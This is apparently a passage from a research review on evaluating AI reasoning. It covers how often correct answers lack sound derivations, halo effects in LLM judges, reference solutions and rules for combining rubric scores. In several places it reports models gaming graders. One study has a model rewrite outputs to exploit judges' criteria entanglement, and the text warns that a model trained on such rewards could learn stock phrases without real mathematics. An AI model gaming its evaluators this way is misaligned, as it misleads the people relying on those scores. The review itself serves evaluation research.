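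GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 can be compared more fairly because all three judges voted on both. GPT-5.5 had slightly more right answers (48.1% against 46.9%), but Kimi K3 had more right answers that were free of shortcuts (41.7% against 38.0%). Each model attempted only about 320 questions, so chance could explain either gap. Even so, an evaluator choosing between them for work that needs derivations would not want to rely on accuracy alone.

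Newer models usually take fewer shortcuts than their predecessors. With a single outside judge for each family, the shortcut rate fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4. In the Claude Opus family, it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8. These rates cover all solutions, including those with wrong answers.

Differences between small models can be larger. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They sampled 16 traces for each problem, kept the 10% in which the model seemed most confident, and had GPT-4o mini rate a selection of them for consistency, logical flow, useful steps and factual grounding. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Math 7B both had 63.6% accuracy, but their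 reasoning scores were 94.0 and 77.5 out of 100, respectively.

The reasoning score mixes soundness with other qualities. Phi-4-Reasoning was right in 79.3% of its most confident traces and scored 69.7 for reasoning, while the DeepSeek model was right in 77.1% and scored 88.5. Pathak and colleagues attribute the difference in scores to degenerate text around short, correct solutions. A low score may therefore reflect rambling rather than a flawed argument. The judge also saw the right answer, and some of the confident traces had wrong answers.

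Formal proofs give cleaner evidence because a program checks them, so style doesn't affect the score. Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, slightly higher than o3. On one of their harder proof-writing tasks, however, o4-mini scored 6% and o3 scored 22%. Both models are now old, but the example shows that when scores are near the maximum, a test that checks only numerical answers can hide a large difference in the ability to write a valid argument.

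### When a good explanation comes with a wrong answer

If a question has one right answer, a complete and sound argument cannot end in a wrong one. The physics results fit this, since all 83 solutions with a wrong answer contained an error. A wrong answer can still follow a mostly sound explanation with one mistake, or a sound explanation that it doesn't match. On a USAMO problem that asked for all whole numbers with a certain property, the model QwQ correctly derived that the even numbers had it. It then gave 2 as its final answer, apparently because it treated the problem as having a single number as its answer.

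An answer can also be marked wrong only because the answer key is wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 HLE physics questions and judged the official answer incorrect or unphysical in 16 of them. The answer key for another question, about metal fatigue, was based on a maximum of ten million load cycles, but one million is an equally standard choice, so a model could reason perfectly and still be marked wrong. Ren and colleagues found defects in about 3% of the questions they sampled, which covered more subjects and sources. An unexpectedly good explanation for an answer marked wrong is therefore a reason to recheck the key.

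A model's verdict and explanation can disagree more easily when a question calls for a judgement. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, asked models whether definitions of software terms were correct, and why. The correct definitions came from an international standard. The researchers falsified others by deleting a phrase or swapping words, such as removing "of a neural network" from the definition of a hyperparameter. They read 200 responses from each of six model set-ups, half with right verdicts and half with wrong ones, and graded the explanations separately.

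| | Lowest rate among the set-ups | Highest rate among the set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict on a correct definition, wrong explanation | 0% | 20% |
| Right verdict on a falsified definition, wrong explanation | 0% | 12% |
| Wrong verdict on a correct definition, accurate explanation | 2% | 62% |
| Wrong verdict on a falsified definition, accurate explanation | 20% | 62% |

The most striking case is GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned on, which rejected 66.8% of the correct definitions. In 62% of the sampled rejections, its criticisms were accurate but it applied too strict a standard. If the sample is typical, about 41% of all its responses to correct definitions were of this kind. The explanations suggest that the model often knew the vocabulary, even though its accuracy alone would suggest otherwise, and that it needed clearer instructions about how precise a definition had to be.

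Claude Opus 4.6 was instead too lenient, accepting 37.0% of the falsified definitions. In 62% of the sampled cases, its explanation mentioned the flaw but treated it as unimportant. Ejaz and colleagues count these explanations as correct reasoning, which is generous, because a reader who took the explanation seriously would have rejected the definition.

A mostly sound attempt can also be worth repairing. Wang and colleagues gave Nemotron its 877 flagged traces and asked it to solve the problems again. Its original answers were right in 57.6% of them. It got 71.2% right when the jury's feedback gave only the location of the defects, and 76.2% when the feedback also described each defect and its severity. Having a second try may explain some of the improvement over the original traces, but it doesn't explain the five-point difference between the two kinds of feedback.

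### Where accuracy can stand in for soundness

Two things largely determine how often right answers lack support: how many questions the model can properly solve, and how easily it can hit the right answer otherwise. Suppose a model can derive the answer to a share *d* of the questions and has a chance *g* of being right on each of the others. The share of its right answers that have no sound argument behind them is

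(1 − *d*)*g* ÷ (*d* + (1 − *d*)*g*).

| | 5% chance of a lucky answer | 50% chance of a lucky answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model can derive 90% of the answers | 0.6% | 5.3% |
| Model can derive 30% of the answers | 10.4% | 53.8% |

This is a simplification, since a model that can derive an answer may still guess it, but it fits the evidence fairly well. Ren and colleagues found shortcuts in only 2.2% of 603 solutions to textbook-level problems, compared with 28.3% for olympiad-level problems and 37.4% for HLE. The form of the answer seems to matter too. On PHYBench, a difficult physics benchmark whose answers are formulas, the rate was 16%, while on HLE's mathematics questions it was 42%. Whole numbers are much easier for a model to search for and check than formulas.

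For strong models on textbook mathematics and science, accuracy is a fair proxy for soundness. It is probably also a fair proxy on multi-step physics questions with exact answers, if someone has checked the answer key. In both cases this holds on average over many questions, but a correct answer doesn't guarantee that every line of its explanation is true, as the 24 physics solutions show.

Accuracy is a poor measure of whether an explanation is sound on very hard mathematics questions with short, checkable answers, and on chemistry questions that ask a model to identify a substance it may simply remember. It is even worse for true-or-false verdicts. GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off gave the right verdict on 96.2% of the falsified software definitions, mainly because it rejected nearly everything, including 83.7% of the correct ones. On proof problems, numerical accuracy can't replace grading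 the proof. This still mattered for some leading models in spring 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47% on that year's USAMO, although the best systems now write proofs that earn full marks.

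## Can graders keep the judgements apart?

Separate scores are useful only if the grader judges each quality separately. Reviewers in the life-cycle assessment study rated accuracy first, and a reviewer who had just given the lowest mark might have marked the explanation down too, whatever its merits. This would be an example of the *halo effect*, in which a grader's impression of one quality, or of the whole output, influences the scores for other qualities. Edward Thorndike documented it in ratings of people in 1920.

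### Correlated scores can be deserved

A grader who gives the same explanations high marks for both soundness and clarity may be showing a halo effect or may be right, since stronger models tend to write explanations that are both sounder and clearer. To tell the difference, researchers estimate the score each output deserves on each criterion and look at how the grader's scores differ from those estimates.

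Suppose four explanations each deserve the same score for soundness as for clarity.

| Explanation | Deserved score on both | Grader 1: soundness, clarity | Grader 2: soundness, clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Second | 4 | 5, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Third | 6 | 5, 7 | 7, 7 |
| Fourth | 8 | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |

Grader 1's scores for soundness and clarity have a correlation of 0.71, but its errors on the two are uncorrelated. When it overrates an explanation's soundness, it is as likely to underrate the clarity as to overrate it. Grader 2 always makes the same error on both criteria, so its errors have a correlation of 1. The correlation between errors is called *residual halo*.

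In practice nobody knows the deserved scores, so a statistical model has to estimate them from everyone's scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, uses a model in which the log odds of a grader giving an essay level *k* on some criterion, rather than the level below, are

essay quality − grader severity − criterion difficulty − height of step *k*,

with one more term for repeated scorings. A strict grader's low marks count as severity here and not as halo. But the model gives each essay a single quality figure, so a grader who honestly thinks more of one essay than the other graders do, on every criterion, will also seem to show a halo effect.

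### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Twelve LLM judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 11 of them also scored 1,400 English essays. The main halo result comes from the Portuguese essays, which the judges scored on five criteria in a single call.

Raw correlations between a judge's five scores averaged from 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge. Residual halo was much lower, averaging 0.264 and ranging from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Differences in essay quality therefore seem to explain much, but not all, of the overlap.

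The judges looked worse than people in the planned comparison, because trained human raters had an average residual halo of only 0.148. However, those raters had scored different essays, in English, on different criteria. Sunkavalli then had the judges score two sets of English essays on the same traits as the human raters.

| | LLM judges, range | LLM judges, median | Two trained human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
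| First set | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second set | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone person in either set. Sunkavalli ran this check after seeing the first result and regards the question as open. That caution is justified because the estimates depend heavily on whose scores go into the statistical model. The same people had a residual halo of 0.00 to 0.26 when the model used only human scores, and 0.36 to 0.59 when it included the LLM judges. This is probably because the 11 judges outweigh the two people in the estimate of what each essay deserves, so a person who disagrees with them about a whole essay appears to have a halo. If so, the second comparison is biased in the judges' favour.

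The audit is good evidence that LLM judges show some halo, but it gives no credible evidence that they show more than trained people. It limited each reply to 100 tokens, so the results may not apply to judges that write out their reasons first.

### When five criteria behave like one

Other studies found that graders separate the judgements less well. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested four LLM judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Each judge compared two responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Although the prompt included an instruction not to mix the criteria, scores on most pairs of criteria correlated above 0.93.

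These are raw correlations, so they include any overlap justified by the responses' actual quality and can't be compared with the 0.264 in the essay audit. The models ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny 2022 model that was probably worse on nearly everything. The prompt also encouraged some overlap, since it stated that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness.

Feuer and colleagues also tried to predict each judge's overall verdicts from its five criterion scores. The scores left 26.2% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o mini and up to 90.5% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning turned off. Some unexplained variation is expected, because the prediction used fixed weights while the prompt told judges to decide how much each criterion mattered for each request. Unreadable judgements may also have contributed. Depending on the set-up, the software failed to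 extract 8% to 40% of DeepSeek's scores and recorded "no preference" instead. An evaluator should therefore check that a judge's outputs are valid before concluding that it cannot follow a rubric.

An experiment can test for halo more directly by changing the outputs. In *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a second model rewrote responses to exploit the judges' tendency to give similar scores on every criterion, which the paper calls criteria entanglement. In creative writing, scores rose by at least half a point for 19% to 38% of rewritten responses, depending on the judge, compared with 4% to 19% in a baseline without rewriting. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest increase, from 8% to 34%.

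The effect was smaller in role-playing, where attacks succeeded 9% to 28% of the time, compared with a baseline of 4% to 15%. Li and colleagues attribute this to judges scoring each dimension separately in that task. This is plausible, but the role-playing judges also deducted points for specific faults instead of giving overall impressions, which could also explain the smaller effect. The rewriting may also have improved some responses.

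### Polish can raise the correctness verdict

Graders may let presentation influence their judgement of correctness, which is a particular worry with proofs because a wrong proof can look like a correct one. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts score 435 model-written proofs of competition problems from 0 to 7. They then built ProofGrader, which gives OpenAI's o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme, and takes the median score from five runs.

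ProofGrader sometimes gave too much credit to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even when a central claim was false. It also treated fatal errors as small gaps in justification. Overall, though, it gave too little credit about as often as too much (12.2% against 10.8%). Some correct proofs lost marks for an early misstep, and others lost marks twice for the same flaw.

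Without the reference solution and marking scheme, o3 graded more leniently, overrating the weakest proofs (those the experts had scored from 0 to 2) by 1.7 points on average. Ma and colleagues suggest that a model grading without these materials has difficulty assessing how much progress a proof makes.

To isolate the effect of style, Li and colleagues took mathematics solutions with known errors and had a model rewrite them to look more like the reference solution, without improving the content. GPT-4o mini then failed to locate 55% of the errors it had found before, compared with 8% in the baseline. The four other judges missed between 27% and 40%, compared with 8% to 27% in the baseline. Li and colleagues suspect that the judges treated stock phrases such as "therefore" as signs of quality. Using such a grader to provide training rewards is especially risky, since a model could learn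 to write the phrases without doing the mathematics.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and planted errors in correct proofs. They produced 48 flawed solutions to the six USAMO problems of 2025, choosing errors that matched specific deductions in the marking scheme. Two experts then graded the solutions. Their agreement was 0.76 on quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and large differences count more than small ones. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the expert grades that closely. This design makes it hard for a grader to rely on a proof's appearance, but the overall agreement score doesn't show how much of the models' error came from doing so.

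Judges can do better when the facts are simple. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) built 100 artificial chatbot conversations designed so that qualities conflict, such as a reply that sounds natural but is factually wrong. Gemini 3 Flash, judging one criterion at a time, gave the expected verdict on factual accuracy 87% of the time. A judge that relied on a single impression of quality would probably have done worse.

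### A right answer can hide bad reasoning

Graders' judgement of an answer also affects their judgement of the explanation. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) studied 20,964 explanations that students had written for their answers to 15 mathematics questions. Experts found 343 cases, or 1.6%, in which a right answer rested on a misconception. For example, a student might work out (−8) − (−5) by subtracting 5 from 8 and making the result negative because the question contains negative numbers. This gives the correct answer, −3, but the same method also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), which equals 3.

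A small classifier trained on such responses found 98% of the misconceptions behind wrong answers but only 57% of those behind right answers. The 98% mostly shows that the classifier could recognise a wrong answer, since every wrong answer in the data came with a misconception. Gemini 3 Flash found 91% of the misconceptions behind wrong answers and 84% of those behind right answers. The figures for right answers are based on only 61 cases, so Gemini's true rate for these could be anywhere from 72% to 91%.

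Gemini also flagged 6% of the sound explanations, which outnumbered flawed explanations with right answers by nearly 37 to 1. Imran and Bulathwela estimate about 4.3 false alarms for each genuine detection. The published rates give about 2.6 if we count only false alarms on sound explanations of right answers. Either way, most of the flags a teacher saw would be wrong. Two Llama models found about as many misconceptions as Gemini but flagged between 32% and 45% of the sound explanations.

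Two of the 15 questions accounted for 71% of the cases, because their numbers happened to make a common mistake give the right answer, as when cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4. An evaluator can avoid many such cases by checking beforehand whether known mistakes give the right answer to a question, and changing its numbers if they do.

The same pattern appears with solutions written by models. Imran and Bulathwela gave Gemini 400 competition solutions that each contained a reasoning error, half with right answers and half with wrong ones. Gemini detected the error in 83% of the solutions with right answers and 93.5% of those with wrong answers. The right answers may have misled it, but the errors in those solutions may also have been subtler.

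In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), ten models had to explain a right answer with a deliberately flawed argument and later judge their own text. Their judgements matched the instruction with an agreement score of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If guessing would be right half the time, the models recognised the flaw in about 79% of cases. When the answer was also wrong, agreement rose to 0.79, or about 90% of cases.

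Agreement ranged from perfect for GPT-4o to slightly below chance for GPT-5. The models did worst on explanations that they had deliberately left incomplete, where agreement was no better than chance. A model may score low even if it judges well, because it may have written a sound explanation when told to write a flawed one, and then judged it accurately. The test would be much stronger if people had confirmed the flaws first.

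### One call per criterion

When a language model scores several criteria in one reply, its earlier scores are in its context as it generates the next. Scoring each criterion in a separate call prevents this, but a polished style can still influence every score because the model reads the whole text each time.

Sunkavalli tried separate calls with six inexpensive judges on 125 of the Portuguese essays. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six judges. This test was exploratory and measured only halo, so it doesn't show whether the separate scores were closer to the human ones.

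*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides better evidence on agreement with people. Three LLM judges assessed 5,003 pairs of outputs and criteria from seven benchmarks with human judgements, once with the whole rubric and once with a separate call for each criterion. The paper compares their accuracy with that of Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities but no text. Jev's verdicts were the same in both comparisons, so it can serve as a fixed baseline.

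| Result, out of 27 comparisons | One criterion per call | Whole rubric in one call |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge significantly more accurate than Jev | 4 | 3 |
| Jev significantly more accurate than LLM judge | 4 | 4 |
| No significant difference | 19 | 20 |

Splitting the rubric hardly changed how the LLM judges compared with Jev. Based on the published ratios, using separate calls cost about 1.8 times as much for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The DeepSeek figure is less certain because the requests went through a different mix of providers each time. Feuer and colleagues also found that judging criteria in isolation changed the scores greatly but left the ranking of models largely the same.

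Testing judges by their agreement with people may understate the benefit of scoring criteria separately, because human scores can have halos too. The human scores for the Portuguese essays had a residual halo of 0.48, higher than that of 11 of the 12 judges. In HelpSteer2, one of the seven benchmarks, human ratings of correctness correlate at 0.94 with ratings of overall helpfulness. If some of that overlap is halo, a judge that separated the criteria perfectly would have lower measured accuracy. A better test would use outputs with one known fault, such as a clear explanation with a planted error, and check that only the relevant score falls.

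Splitting the judgements can introduce errors. Li and colleagues had judges look for faults in role-playing dialogues that contained up to 20. Judges that considered all the dimensions together never found more than about 15. Judging one dimension at a time removed this limit, but the judges then reported one or two faults in dialogues that had none.

Weaker judges may benefit more from grading in steps. Ma and colleagues tried two-step proof grading, in which the judge first decided whether the proof was correct and listed its errors, then gave a score. This reduced o4-mini's average error from 1.37 points to 1.25 but increased o3's from 0.96 to 1.07.

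Separate calls cost modestly more, so they are a reasonable choice when someone will use the individual scores, for instance to decide whether a model needs better reasoning or better writing. There is little evidence that they improve a total score or a ranking.

### Hiding the answer

If a right answer makes a judge too generous about the reasoning, removing the answer first might help. Imran and Bulathwela's exploratory analysis of which words influenced the classifications suggests why. When a model missed a misconception behind a right answer, the words of the answer had more influence than those of the explanation, and the reverse was true when it caught the misconception.

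Their 400 competition solutions would suit a direct test in which a judge grades each solution with and without its final answer. If hiding the correct answers raised error detection from 83% towards 93.5%, the answers had been misleading the judge. If detection stayed at 83%, the errors were probably harder to find. Without such a comparison, hiding the answer is a sensible precaution, but its benefit is unproven.

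Hiding the answer from the judge would also be hard to do completely, because the answer often appears in the last lines of the working and a strong judge may solve the problem for itself. A judge that cannot see the answer would not notice when the explanation supports a different option from the one the model chose.

The score that Shukla and colleagues propose avoids this problem by using two checks. A verifier judges each step from only the problem and the steps so far, so no separate final answer can sway it. A second check tests whether the answer follows from the complete reasoning. An evaluator could divide the task the same way for human graders, by having them grade the working before they see the final answer.

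### Giving the judge a reference solution

A reference solution gives the judge a better basis for scoring than appearance. Ma and colleagues measured how much different aids helped. The table shows the average distance between a judge's score and the experts' score on the scale from 0 to 7.

| Judge | No aids | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
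| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme, which lists the steps that earn points and the mistakes that lose them, helped every judge much more than the reference solution did. Three of the four judges did slightly or clearly worse with both than with the scheme alone. The gains from the scheme are large compared with any from separate calls.

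Some of the improvement comes from giving the grader the same marking schemes as the experts, so that it follows the same conventions. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme for the same problem, its agreement with the experts fell. But examination boards also use shared schemes to get human markers to agree, and this is a fair way to improve a grader if the scheme reflects what the evaluator wants to measure. The schemes need not be expensive, since Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote these and the experts considered about 85% of them reasonable.

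References can also mislead a judge. Li and colleagues found that judges tended to penalise valid solutions that differed from the reference. In a separate test, judges had to score the better of two responses higher. A model-written reference answer raised their accuracy by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points on ordinary pairs, but lowered it by 0.2 to 4.5 points when a model had rewritten the worse response to exploit the reference. Telling judges to accept other valid methods may help. With o3, a prompt to credit equivalent steps worked better than one requiring strict adherence to the scheme, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better with the strict prompt.

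### More judges, and permission to abstain

Combining several scores from one judge makes the result steadier but cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. For o3, taking the median of five runs reduced the average error on proofs only from 0.98 to 0.93. Sunkavalli likewise found that repeated scoring made the judges more consistent but did not bring them to human-level accuracy. Some judges were also consistently severe, which repeated scoring would not fix. On the Portuguese essays, which were scored out of 1,000, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below the human reference.

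Combining different models helps less than one might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, a panel that took the median verdict was never significantly more accurate than its best member. On seven sets of graded criteria, the researchers selected the wrong answers in which Jev was most confident. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answers 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. If all the models on a panel give higher scores to the same polished style, their agreement would therefore make the halo effect look more credible. Having a human expert grade a sample of outputs is likely to reveal more than adding another model.

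Leakage can also occur when an output has no explanation to grade. If the output is only the letter B, a judge that must score the explanation may base the score on whether B is correct. Autorubric lets the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion, and lets the evaluator choose whether to skip that criterion, give it zero, give partial credit or count it as failed. As with invalid outputs, this choice changes the score. If a response meets four of five equally weighted criteria and the judge cannot assess the fifth, it gets 100% if the evaluator skips the fifth and 80% if they give it zero.

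A judge that abstains on difficult cases will look more accurate than it is, as will a model that declines hard questions. The evaluator should report how often each judge abstains on each criterion, and have a person read some of the outputs that judges abstained on to check whether the information needed to judge them was missing.

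## How should the verdicts be combined, and when is one score enough?

An evaluator who scores validity, correctness and explanation quality separately often has to combine the scores so that someone can choose a system. The method of combining them determines how much strength in one quality makes up for weakness in another. Different methods can therefore pick different winners, even if everyone agrees on the individual verdicts.

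### The same results, two different winners

Suppose two systems attempt the same 100 items, and a grader marks each answer yes or no for validity, correctness and explanation quality. An explanation of a wrong answer counts as good if it is clear and uses the right method despite a slip.

| Outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, good explanation | 57 | 45 |
| Right answer, poor explanation | 3 | 30 |
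| Wrong answer, good explanation | 33 | 5 |
| Wrong answer, poor explanation | 7 | 10 |
| Invalid output | 0 | 10 |

Model A has 100 valid outputs, 60 right answers and 90 good explanations. Model B has 90 valid outputs, 75 right answers and 50 good explanations. Here is how they compare under several rules for combining the scores.

| Rule | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60 | 75 | B |
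| Weighted average: validity 0.2, correctness 0.6, explanation 0.2 | 74 | 73 | A |
| Weighted average: validity 0.1, correctness 0.8, explanation 0.1 | 67 | 74 | B |
| Gate: only right answers earn credit, 80% for the answer and 20% for the explanation | 59.4 | 69 | B |
| Joint rate: valid, correct and well explained | 57 | 45 | A |
| Good explanations among right answers only | 95% | 60% | A |

### Weighted averages

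If *V*, *C* and *E* are the percentages of outputs that are valid, correct and well explained, the weighted average is

*vV* + *cC* + *eE*,

where the weights *v*, *c* and *e* add up to 1. The weights work like exchange rates. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, three good explanations are worth as much as one right answer, even if all three accompany wrong answers. With 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, it takes eight.

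Under the first set of weights, A scores 20 + 36 + 18 = 74 and B scores 18 + 45 + 10 = 73. If validity and explanation have equal weights, B overtakes A when the weight on correctness rises above 0.625. Few evaluators could justify choosing 0.6 over 0.65, so A's one-point lead means very little.

A criterion's influence on the ranking also depends on how much the systems differ on it, so its weight alone is a poor guide. B leads by 15 points on correctness, which becomes 9 points in the combined score at a weight of 0.6. A leads by 40 points on explanations, which becomes 8 points at a weight of 0.2. Correctness therefore has only slightly more influence than explanation quality, despite having three times the weight.

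Wrong answers contribute 14.6 of A's 74 points, compared with 4 of B's 73. A's 40 wrong answers earn 8 points for being valid, and the 33 with good explanations earn another 6.6. If explanations of wrong answers earned nothing, B would lead by 72 to 67.4.

A weighted average makes sense when each quality is worth having for its own sake. The rubric for papers in MIT's *Seminar in Number Theory* (2026) gives mathematical correctness 40% of the grade and divides the rest between exposition and writing process. A student who scored 2 out of 5 for the mathematics and 5 for everything else would average 3.8. That seems fair in a course that teaches people to write mathematics, but it wouldn't suit a benchmark for people who want to know whether a theorem is true.

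### Gates, joint rates and strict priority

A gate gives no credit to an output that fails the gated criterion. If each right answer earns a share *s* for the answer and the rest for a good explanation, the score is

*s* × (right answers) + (1 − *s*) × (right answers with good explanations).

With *s* at 0.8, A gets 48 + 11.4 = 59.4 and B gets 60 + 9 = 69. A overtakes B only if *s* is below 4/9, so the explanation would have to make up more than half of a right answer's value. Giving a wrong answer no credit, however well the model explains it, is a value judgement.

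The joint rate counts an output only if it passes every criterion. It suits a reader who must be able to check an answer before using it, such as an engineer signing off a calculation. For someone who only wants the answer, it scores B too low, because it treats 30 right answers with poor explanations the same as invalid outputs.

An evaluator has to calculate the joint rate from the individual outputs. Multiplying the three overall rates gives 54% for A and 34% for B, but the actual joint rates are 57% and 45%. The products are too low partly because good explanations are more common among right answers, and partly because multiplying counts B's invalid outputs twice, as they already lower its accuracy. The totals alone give only a range. If a system has *C* right answers and *E* good explanations out of 100, the number of outputs with both is at least *C* + *E* − 100 (or zero, if that is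 negative) and at most the smaller of *C* and *E*. The range is 50 to 60 for A and 25 to 50 for B.

Gates also magnify grading errors. If a grader wrongly fails 5% of satisfactory outputs on each criterion, independently, a perfect system would have a joint rate of about 86% with three criteria and 60% with ten. Its weighted average would be 95% in both cases.

Strict priority ranks systems by correctness and uses explanation quality only to break ties, so one extra right answer outweighs any number of good explanations. B wins easily here, but when systems are close, the ranking can depend on chance. On 100 items, a difference of one or two right answers is well within what chance would produce.

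The obvious remedy, treating small differences (say, up to three points in accuracy) as ties, can also go wrong.

| System | Accuracy | Good explanations |
|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 90 |
| Y | 72 | 80 |
| Z | 74 | 70 |

Suppose system X ties with system Y on accuracy and has better explanations, so X beats Y. Y beats Z in the same way. But Z is four points more accurate than X, which is too large a gap to count as a tie, so Z beats X. Each system loses to another, and there is no winner. An evaluator can avoid this by considering only the systems within three points of the most accurate one and choosing the one with the best explanations. Y would then win, but the result would depend on which systems were compared, because X would win if Z were left out.

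### What is a well-explained wrong answer worth?

The rules above can hide the question that matters most in comparing A and B. It is easier to see if we give each of the five outcomes a value. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 with a good explanation and 0.7 with a poor one, while invalid outputs and badly explained wrong answers are worth nothing. Let *g* be the value of a wrong answer with a good explanation. Then

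A = 59.1 + 33*g*, and B = 66 + 5*g*.

A leads only if *g* is above about 0.25. A programmer who will use the explanation to find and fix the slip might set *g* at 0.5. Someone who can't check the answer may be worse off with a clear explanation, because it makes the wrong answer more convincing. If *g* is −0.5, B leads by 63.5 to 42.6.

A weighted average can't represent this second reader. It adds the same amount for a good explanation whether the answer is right or wrong.

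### Explanations of right answers only

Another approach is to report accuracy, then rate explanations only for correct answers. Camburu and colleagues did this in 2018 with e-SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and explains why. For example, a sentence describing a man asleep on a train contradicts one describing him driving it. A model that answers that the first implies the second can hardly give a good reason, so rating explanations for wrong answers would mostly measure accuracy again.

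This conditional score keeps well-written wrong answers from raising a system's rating, but it rates each system on a different set of items. A's explanations are rated on 60 items and B's on 75, and the two sets may share as few as 35 items. B could have explained all 35 of these well and A only 32. B would then score higher than A on the shared items, 100% against 91%, even though B's conditional score is 60% and A's is 95%.

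The evaluator can restrict the comparison to items that both systems got right, as the ProofRank benchmark does for proofs. This works well for two systems, but with 20, few items may be left, and most will be easy.

A conditional score can also improve when a system gets worse. If B had got its 30 poorly explained items wrong, its accuracy would have dropped from 75% to 45% and its conditional score would have risen from 60% to 100%. So the conditional score should always appear beside accuracy. Multiplying the two gives the joint rate, which is 45% for B in both cases.

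### When one criterion depends on another

A rubric can also make one criterion a prerequisite for others. Suppose a model has to read the total from an invoice (3 points), convert it to euros (2 points) and explain the conversion (1 point). It misreads the total, then converts the wrong figure correctly and explains the conversion. A plain sum gives it 3 points out of 6. If reading the total correctly is a prerequisite for the other two criteria, it gets 0.

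The plain sum is better for finding out which skills the model lacks, while the prerequisite is better for deciding whether to use the model's figure. The prerequisite also increases the effect of a grading error. If a grader wrongly marks a correct total as misread, the model loses three points under the plain sum and all six under the prerequisite.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, includes independent criteria in its definition of a rubric. Independence is a reasonable aim for short outputs but hard to achieve for proofs, where one lemma often relies on the one before.

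*PACE* (2026), which tests a system for proving research-level theorems, allows for this in its scoring. An LLM judge grades each mathematical claim from 0 to 4. The score for a task is

the larger of 0 and (the sum of all *a* − the sum of all *d*),

where each *a* is the weighted credit for one checkpoint after an adjustment for dependencies, and each *d* is a deduction for a further gap in the argument. If three checkpoints earned 40, 25 and 10 points and one gap cost 15, the score would be 60. *PACE* also reports how often a submission proves the original theorems completely. Having both figures helps, since 60 points is useful information about progress but nobody can cite 60% of a theorem.

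### First Proof's second batch

First Proof combines verdicts by expert judgement. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, and ran four AI systems on them. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three, built by teams at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, UCLA, and Princeton, were harnesses, which are programs that call public models many times and check their work.

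Each system had 24 hours, without human help, to return ten separate files of at most 12 pages each in LaTeX, the standard typesetting format for mathematics. The files had to compile without changes, but the organisers enforced this rule leniently and tried to repair minor formatting errors.

The systems produced 39 solutions instead of 40 because ProofCouncil, the ETH Zurich and Aarhus harness, ran out of time on Problem 6 when errors on OpenAI's servers persisted. Abouzaid and colleagues left that entry blank, but thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have received the top grade. Six of ProofCouncil's solutions passed, so its score is six out of nine if we exclude the missing solution, six out of ten if we count it as a failure, and seven out of ten if we assume it would have passed. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*,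 reported six out of ten. First Proof later announced that nine was an improvement of two, which implies an earlier score of seven.

Thirty specialists refereed the solutions, two or three per solution, without knowing which system had written each one. The organisers asked them to give the most weight to correctness, but also to assess novelty, exposition and citations. The editors then used the reports to give each solution one of four verdicts.

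| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | All objections are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that needs significant work | 3 |
| Reject | An approach that is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

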